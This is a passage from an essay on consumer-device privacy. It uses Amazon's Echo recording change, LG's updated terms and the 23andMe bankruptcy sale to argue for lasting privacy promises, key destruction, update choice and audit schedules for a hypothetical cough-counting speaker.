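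Amazon moved the affected owners to the "Don't save recordings" setting, under which each recording goes to Amazon's cloud and Amazon deletes it after processing the request. Amazon also said it would delete any recordings it had saved earlier, according to Android Authority's *Your Amazon Echo is losing the ability to process Alexa commands on-device* (2025). The article appeared on 17 March, 11 days before the change.

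The two settings sound alike, but an owner could partly check the old one. Ten seconds of compressed speech takes up roughly 30 KB and its transcript about 150 bytes, so the size of the upload would have suggested which of them the Echo was sending. After people had bought their Echos, an update replaced this technical barrier with a policy of deleting recordings, and nobody outside Amazon can check whether the company follows it.

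### New terms and new owners

In *Atualizações aos Termos de Utilização e Política de Privacidade* (2026), LG told Portuguese customers that new terms and a new privacy policy would apply from 29 April 2026, with changes to the data it collects and to its AI services. Customers who disagreed could delete their LG accounts, which is a poor choice for someone who has already paid for a television. According to i24NEWS, LG had earlier added compulsory arbitration to its terms, which makes it harder for customers to sue together.

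A sale or bankruptcy can put a different company in charge of the data. The genetic-testing company 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025 with the data of about 15 million customers. Under American bankruptcy law, if a sale would conflict with the company's privacy policy, the court must appoint an ombudsman to examine it, and the judge must approve the sale. The court appointed one, and many states went to court to oppose a sale without customers' consent. A non-profit led by 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki won the bidding, paid $305 million, and promised to follow the existing privacy policies and let customers delete their data.

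That was a fairly good outcome, but it depended on a willing buyer and a lot of public attention. A bankrupt maker of bedroom speakers would be less likely to have either, and its cough counts might be among the few things its creditors could sell.

### Making the promise last

The maker can write a fixed term into the contract of sale. For the version of the speaker that keeps its counts at home, it might read:

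> For at least seven years after you buy this speaker, it will count coughs without sending them to us, and we will supply security fixes for the software that does this. If we sell the business, the buyer must keep this promise. If anyone breaks it, you can return the speaker for a full refund. Our promise not to use your data for advertising has no end date.

Without the last sentence, the maker could use old counts in year eight, once the seven-year term had ended. The refund gives a solvent company a reason to keep its word, but it is worth little if the company goes bankrupt.

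Owners also need to be able to refuse an update. Makers often combine security fixes with new features, so refusing a new advertising function can mean keeping a known flaw. Releasing the two separately solves this, though the maker then has to maintain an older version for longer. Refusing an update works best when the speaker doesn't depend on a server, because a maker can render even a device that hasn't been updated useless by switching off its service.

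Destroying encryption keys is the best way to protect counts that do reach the maker from a future owner. The maker encrypts each month's counts with a separate key, kept in hardware that won't export it, and destroys the key when the retention period ends. Every encrypted copy then becomes unreadable, including forgotten backups. Destroying a key doesn't affect readable copies or models already trained on the counts, so the auditor has to look for those beforehand.

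Testers can't repeat every test for each release. If the speaker gets 12 updates a year, repeating the six-week advertising experiment each time would take 72 weeks. The maker can run quick checks on every release, such as playing recorded coughs overnight while capturing traffic, and replaying one day's advertisement requests. It can run the long experiment once a year and for any release that changes the cough software, the telemetry or the advertising code. Outside testers can follow the same schedule if the maker announces releases in advance.

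### Does advertising keep the price down?

Makers can object that all this costs money and that advertising revenue lets them sell devices cheaply. In a competitive market, some of the advertising revenue of a company like Vizio probably does reach buyers as lower prices, and people with little money benefit most from a cheap television.

But household inferences bring in only part of the maker's advertising revenue, and the maker could give up that part and keep advertising. In the earlier cough-syrup example, the label was worth $4 per thousand showings. If a speaker plays five advertisements a day and someone in the home is ill on 10% of days, the label applies to about 180 showings a year and earns around 73 cents, or less than $4 over five years. These numbers are invented, and labels for insomnia or low mood would add to the total.

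The argument also depends on buyers knowing what they are trading. They can see a device's price but not the value of the data it collects, so a maker that gives up the data revenue looks expensive for no visible reason. Amazon has long sold Kindle e-readers at a discount to people who accept advertisements on the lock screen, and it lists both prices on the same page. A speaker maker could offer the same choice with ordinary advertisements, without using cough counts for advertising in either version. If the maker says it can't afford to do this, an auditor can ask how much revenue the counts bring in.
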